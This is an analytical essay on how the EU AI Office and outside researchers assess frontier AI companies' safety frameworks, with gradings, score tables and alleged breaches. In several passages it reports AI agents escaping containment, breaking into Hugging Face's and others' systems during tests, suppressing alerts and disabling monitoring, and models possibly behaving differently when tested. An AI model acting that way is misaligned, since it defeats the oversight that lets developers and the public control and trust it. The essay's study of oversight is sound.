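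The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. They can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on evaluation methods and on which models should count as posing systemic risk. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The panel contributed questions to the November requests and is now deciding what to work on first in areas such as evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control.

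Most of the panel's members work in academia, but some come from the small group of organisations that test companies' models, including Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI. Their experience is the reason to have them on the panel, but it could also mean that they advise on standards their own organisations would have to meet, or on a developer that gives those organisations access. The Commission publishes members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can spot such conflicts, but someone still has to decide when a member should step aside.

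For cyber risk, the Office has contracted a consortium of two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and the French national testing laboratory LNE. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* reports that Capgemini will model emerging threats, develop evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and carry out technical assessments at the Office's request. This should let the Office test a model sooner than if it had to recruit a full team first.

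Capgemini also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with model developers. The Office could address this by applying the independence criteria from its July workshop to its own contractors. The contract doesn't make audits compulsory before a model is released, and the AI Act doesn't require the Commission's approval for release, though ITPro suggests that the consortium's work could lead to compulsory pre-release audits.

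### Can the Office check what companies tell it?

Martino Lena argues that access alone will not make the Office independent of the companies it supervises, because those companies still partly define what counts as safe. She points to Astra, whose system card OpenAI used to disclose that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. An outside expert with complete access would presumably find the same decline. But the Code does not limit how much monitorability a developer can lose, so the expert would have no agreed standard for judging whether OpenAI had gone too far.

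The Commission has not clearly defined when a model is too dangerous to release either. Virkkunen said in October that a company should not put a system on the market if the company itself calls it very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Code, however, allows a company to release a dangerous model if its safeguards make the risk acceptable.

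The opposing view is that a regulator does not need to define everything in advance. Signatories must justify their criteria, and the Office can reject a weak justification. If OpenAI's explanation of the lost monitorability were unconvincing, the Office could demand the underlying data, have its own experts test the model and order stronger safeguards. OpenAI could challenge the order in court, and the judgment would help settle what the law requires. Competition authorities enforce broad standards in a similar way against companies that hold most of the evidence. This approach answers the problem of definitions well, provided the Office is willing to take a position and has enough experts to defend it.

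A legal demand for evidence is less helpful when the company has none, as when nobody has noticed the incident. Virkkunen acknowledged in November that developers are sometimes unaware of what their agents have done, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

Such incidents are also hard for an inspector to find. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three cases of unauthorised access. If the Office had picked 1,000 of those runs at random, it would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of including any of the three:

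$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{3}{140{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.02$$

The Office therefore has to rely on the company to search its own records, but it can check how well the company searches. It could ask the company to plant 20 simulated break-ins in its logs without telling the team that reviews the logs. If the team found only 12, the Office would have reason to suspect that real incidents had gone unnoticed too.

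The November questions give the Office a simpler check. OpenAI and Anthropic had to list every breach of containment, and researchers and journalists have independently uncovered several. If a company left out a case it knew about, the Office could fine it for an incomplete answer without first deciding how much risk is acceptable.

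## How far company practice matches the written standards

While the AI Office reviews the companies' replies, most public comparisons of companies with a written standard come from researchers outside government. They read safety frameworks, system cards and survey answers, so they mainly learn what companies say they do. Some check whether any company has promised a given measure, while others grade each company's promises, and the two methods give very different impressions of the industry.

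### Looking for precedents

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, which Lily Stelling and seven co-authors published on 11 July 2025, follows the Code's wording more closely than any other comparison. For each safety measure in the draft Code, they looked for relevant passages in the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. They gave no scores and warned against treating the mapping as a sign of legal compliance.

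This is good evidence that some companies would consider the measures in the Code. It is much weaker evidence about any particular company, partly because a different set of five companies could account for each measure.

The mapping also used the Code's third draft, which had 16 safety and security commitments. The final text, published the day before the mapping, has ten. The drafters merged and reworded provisions, so a passage that fitted a draft measure may not satisfy the final measure with the most similar title, and checking this would require repeating the mapping with the final text.

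More basically, quoting a company's promise doesn't prove that the company kept it. The sentence "we will have outsiders test each model before release" in a company's framework counts as a precedent even if the company has never hired an outsider. Model cards are somewhat better evidence because they describe tests on a particular model, but they are still the company's own account.

METR has made a similar comparison, but it starts from companies' safety policies instead of the Code. It lists the components the policies share, such as capability thresholds, with extracts. The first edition, from August 2024, covered the only three detailed policies at the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The December 2025 edition covers twelve, which shows that written policies quickly became normal among leading developers. But METR doesn't grade the policies, so one with a single vague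 threshold counts as having capability thresholds, just as one with six measurable thresholds does.

### Grading the frameworks

Researchers proposed ways to grade companies' AI safety frameworks almost as soon as companies began publishing them. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggested seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. They offered only a sample grading to show how the rubric would work.

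The most detailed grading so far comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that researches AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks companies had published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups covering risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. The criteria come from an earlier proposal that adapts practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

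Two researchers scored the frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, and two others reviewed the scores. A bare mention earned 10 per cent, and a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps earned 50. Commitments worded with "may" scored lower than those worded with "will".

| Company | Overall score | Company | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
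| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | NVIDIA | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54 per cent if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. For governance alone it would score 75 per cent, against a median of 20, so companies could improve a great deal in that area just by borrowing from one another. For risk analysis it would score only 39 per cent, probably because the methods are still immature.

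Several of the lowest scores are for practices now in the Code. No framework scored above 10 per cent on finding kinds of risk that nobody had listed in advance, which is the purpose of the Code's open search. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. A company needs something like both to be presumed compliant under Commitment 8.

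Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own learning than as a way for outsiders to hold it to account, which seems right for the documents they read. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is measured against a deliberately aspirational standard, so it doesn't mean that the company does a third of what safety requires. An industry a few years old would be expected to fall short of a standard that aviation took decades to develop.

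The scores are also based only on what companies' documents state, so a company with strict unwritten procedures gets a low mark and one that ignores its own policy can get a high mark. They are a limited measure of quality too, because a company can define a capability threshold clearly but set it far too high to be useful. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They give detailed reasons for each score, which lets readers check whether this involvement affected the scoring.

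The scores also depend on the choice of document. For Anthropic, the assessment used version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy rather than the separate compliance framework the company published in December 2025, because the policy was more comprehensive. The policy has since changed completely, and SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, so the scores in the table are best read as a record of the 2025 frameworks.

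### Why precedents are common and marks are low

The contrast between the mapping and the grading comes from what the researchers counted. It can't come from one research team being more generous than the other, because Stelling led both. The table illustrates the difference with five invented companies and four measures. Each number is a score for how well the company's framework covers the measure.

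| Measure | A | B | C | D | E | Companies with a relevant passage | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the next risk tier | 75 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 75 |
| Safety margin | 10 | 50 | 0 | 25 | 10 | 4 | 50 |
| Outside evaluation | 0 | 25 | 75 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 75 |
| Independent risk officer | 25 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 3 | 50 |
| Average | 27.5 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 21.3 | 2.5 | | 62.5 |

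The mapping shows that at least three of the five companies had addressed every measure, but the companies' median score was about 21 per cent and the top score was below 28. Both results are right because the mapping records whether a company addressed a measure, not how thoroughly. Company B's 10 per cent for forecasting, for example, might reflect a single sentence saying that it "considers future capabilities", which the mapping counts as much as Company A's worked-out forecast.

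The invented figures follow roughly the same pattern as the real ones. Good provisions exist for each measure, but no company has adopted most of them. A regulator is therefore better off using the mapping to decide what it can reasonably ask of companies, and the grades to decide which company to ask first.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence for 37 indicators from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks, and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades.

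The table compares the overall results, out of 4.3, with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Grade for safety framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− |
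| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

Seven of the eight companies that appear in both editions scored lower in 2026. The drops for the top three are too small to mean much, because the institute added two indicators and a new expert between editions. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C in the summary table because its score dropped by 0.03 points, but it is still listed as C+ elsewhere in the same edition. The drops for xAI and DeepSeek are large enough to take more seriously, although for the first time xAI did not answer the survey, so the experts had less information on which to give it credit.

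The experts' comments are often more informative than the grades. They found that no company had measured uplift from the flagship models under review in trials with human participants, and that almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how the timing of outside testing related to internal use, saying that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. The experts also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause.

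OpenAI and Anthropic both received a C+ for risk assessment, the highest grade in that area, with OpenAI slightly ahead. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The experts could read about the range of OpenAI's evaluations, but they would have found little in public documents about how staff would respond to an alert during an evaluation.

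A company can also get a bad grade for not publishing information. Mistral got an F for its safety framework because it had not published one. The AI Office may have a framework from Mistral that the experts haven't read, so the F is a fair grade for public accountability but doesn't measure how Mistral manages risk. The Future of Life Institute accepts that it can't verify companies' claims, and it doesn't grade the security of model parameters because companies disclose too little.

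Some indicators also cover more than safety practice itself. Companies gain credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful developer might reasonably decline to endorse that call.

Anthropic and OpenAI lead both the index and SaferAI's scores, but the two assessments are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators to assess frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence. They disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead because its framework sets out more explicit threat scenarios and relies less on discretionary wording, while the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead overall. A third ranking, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Readers could reasonably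 prefer different rankings depending on whether they care more about written promises or about research and disclosure.

None of these gradings measures compliance with the final Code. The institute gave its experts a summary of the relevant Code provisions and US state laws as background, but told them to use their own judgement. Stelling and colleagues suggest that others could adapt their criteria to the Code. This would be worth doing, particularly if the graders could see the frameworks that companies send to the AI Office.

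### Alleged breaches

A grade for a framework doesn't measure whether the company follows it. Failures are easiest to establish when a company promised a document and did not produce it. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that had joined the Seoul commitments but had not published the framework they promised, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Neither of these two had published one by June 2026, according to the index, and neither seems to have suffered much for it.

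xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it published Grok 4's model card about six weeks after releasing the model in July 2025. Its draft framework had also included specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber tests. The final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds. Since xAI can't breach thresholds it has removed, counting only breaches would make the company look better than it should.

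The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the extra safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI disputes the claim. The safeguards were meant to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to reach that level, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It was released on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 made large developers' published frameworks binding in California.

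OpenAI did not claim to have applied them. It said the framework required them only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intention in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no long-range autonomy, so it considered the model compliant.

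The Midas Project argued in reply that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had also criticised Anthropic's compliance framework, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

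The second reply seems stronger. SB 53 lets a company choose its own framework and change it, so OpenAI could easily have amended the sentence in January. It instead clarified the sentence in the report on the model whose release depended on it, and so decided what its own rule meant when it had the most to gain from a lenient reading. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. In other cases, it has treated a model as dangerous when it couldn't rule a capability out. If it had done the same here, even its own reading would have required the safeguards.

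OpenAI may still be right about what the framework meant, and no authority has publicly ruled on it. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by writing a vague framework, though vagueness also lowers its score in the gradings.

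On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a different matter, the Hugging Face attack, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state is asking the court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices in question.

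OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The Attorney General's office says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. No court has ruled on the allegations.

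Under these older laws, the state need not prove that OpenAI broke a particular clause of its own policy, which avoids the difficulty in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. But the court will have to decide what safeguards would have been adequate, with little precedent to guide it. The case could matter to developers everywhere if the court describes the precautions a reasonable company takes when testing a dangerous model.

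Outsiders learned about all these cases because the company had published something they could check or because the failure affected someone else. Lapses that stay inside a company are much harder to count. Anthropic's 2024 list of four of its own lapses is useful partly because such lists are rare.

### Whether the practices reduce harm

Even if a company scored 100 per cent and kept every promise, it would be unclear how much safer its models were. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on real-world effectiveness limited, and the gradings add little to it. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap between typical frameworks and the best available provisions could improve safety substantially, but they assume, without testing it, that better frameworks go with lower risk.

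The index grades frameworks and current harms separately, which allows a rough check of whether companies with better frameworks also do better in practice. Across the nine companies, the two sets of grades have a correlation of about 0.7. This may be inflated, because the same panel gave both grades and an expert who admires a company's framework may be more forgiving about its record. There are also clear exceptions, since Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework and each received a C− for current harms, while Meta had published one and received a D−.

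The frameworks exist mainly to prevent catastrophes such as biological attacks, but the experts mostly considered other harms. They looked at safety benchmarks, privacy, military use, lawsuits over suicides, and reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of minors. These issues are serious, but a company could handle them well and catastrophic risks badly, or the reverse.

Nor does the absence of an AI-enabled catastrophe settle much. The oldest framework dates back only about three years. If catastrophes occurred at random at an average rate of one a year, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in three years:

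$$e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

Three years without a catastrophe can rule out only a very high rate of catastrophes, and the record would be the same if the models had been too weak to cause one.

There are more known incidents, but they are hard to interpret. The two companies with the best grades, Anthropic and OpenAI, are also the ones whose agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. This could mean that their risk management made little difference. It could also mean that they had the most capable agents, ran more dangerous tests and searched their logs more thoroughly than their competitors, since a company that doesn't search its logs won't find incidents to report.

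The incidents help show where individual practices fail. In June, monitoring alerted OpenAI's staff, and they let the test continue. One of the index's experts made the general point that "detection is not prevention". Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. The Associated Press reports that the California complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. This evidence concerns one kind of safeguard at one company, and OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing it, but it gives a reason to doubt that a framework with more monitoring is necessarily safer.

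Companies could produce better evidence for safeguards against common forms of misuse. A developer could switch on a new filter for a random half of its accounts for a month, leave its existing safeguards in place for everyone, and compare how many people in each half managed to misuse the model. This is difficult because successful misuse is rare. Suppose one user in 100,000 succeeds without the new filter and the filter halves that rate. With a million users in each half, the company would expect ten cases without the filter and five with it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. With ten million in each half, it would expect 100 and 50, which would be convincing, but only the largest developers have that many users. Reviewers would also have to search for misuse equally hard in both halves.

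No such experiment is possible for a biological attack, so the case for most of the practices there rests on reasoning and on the record of other industries, where similar analysis, independent review and reporting accompanied large improvements in safety. That analogy deserves some weight, but Stelling and colleagues, whose criteria depend on it, explain why it may fail. Aviation learned from many limited accidents, while some AI accidents might be too large to learn from. AI models, unlike aircraft, may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.
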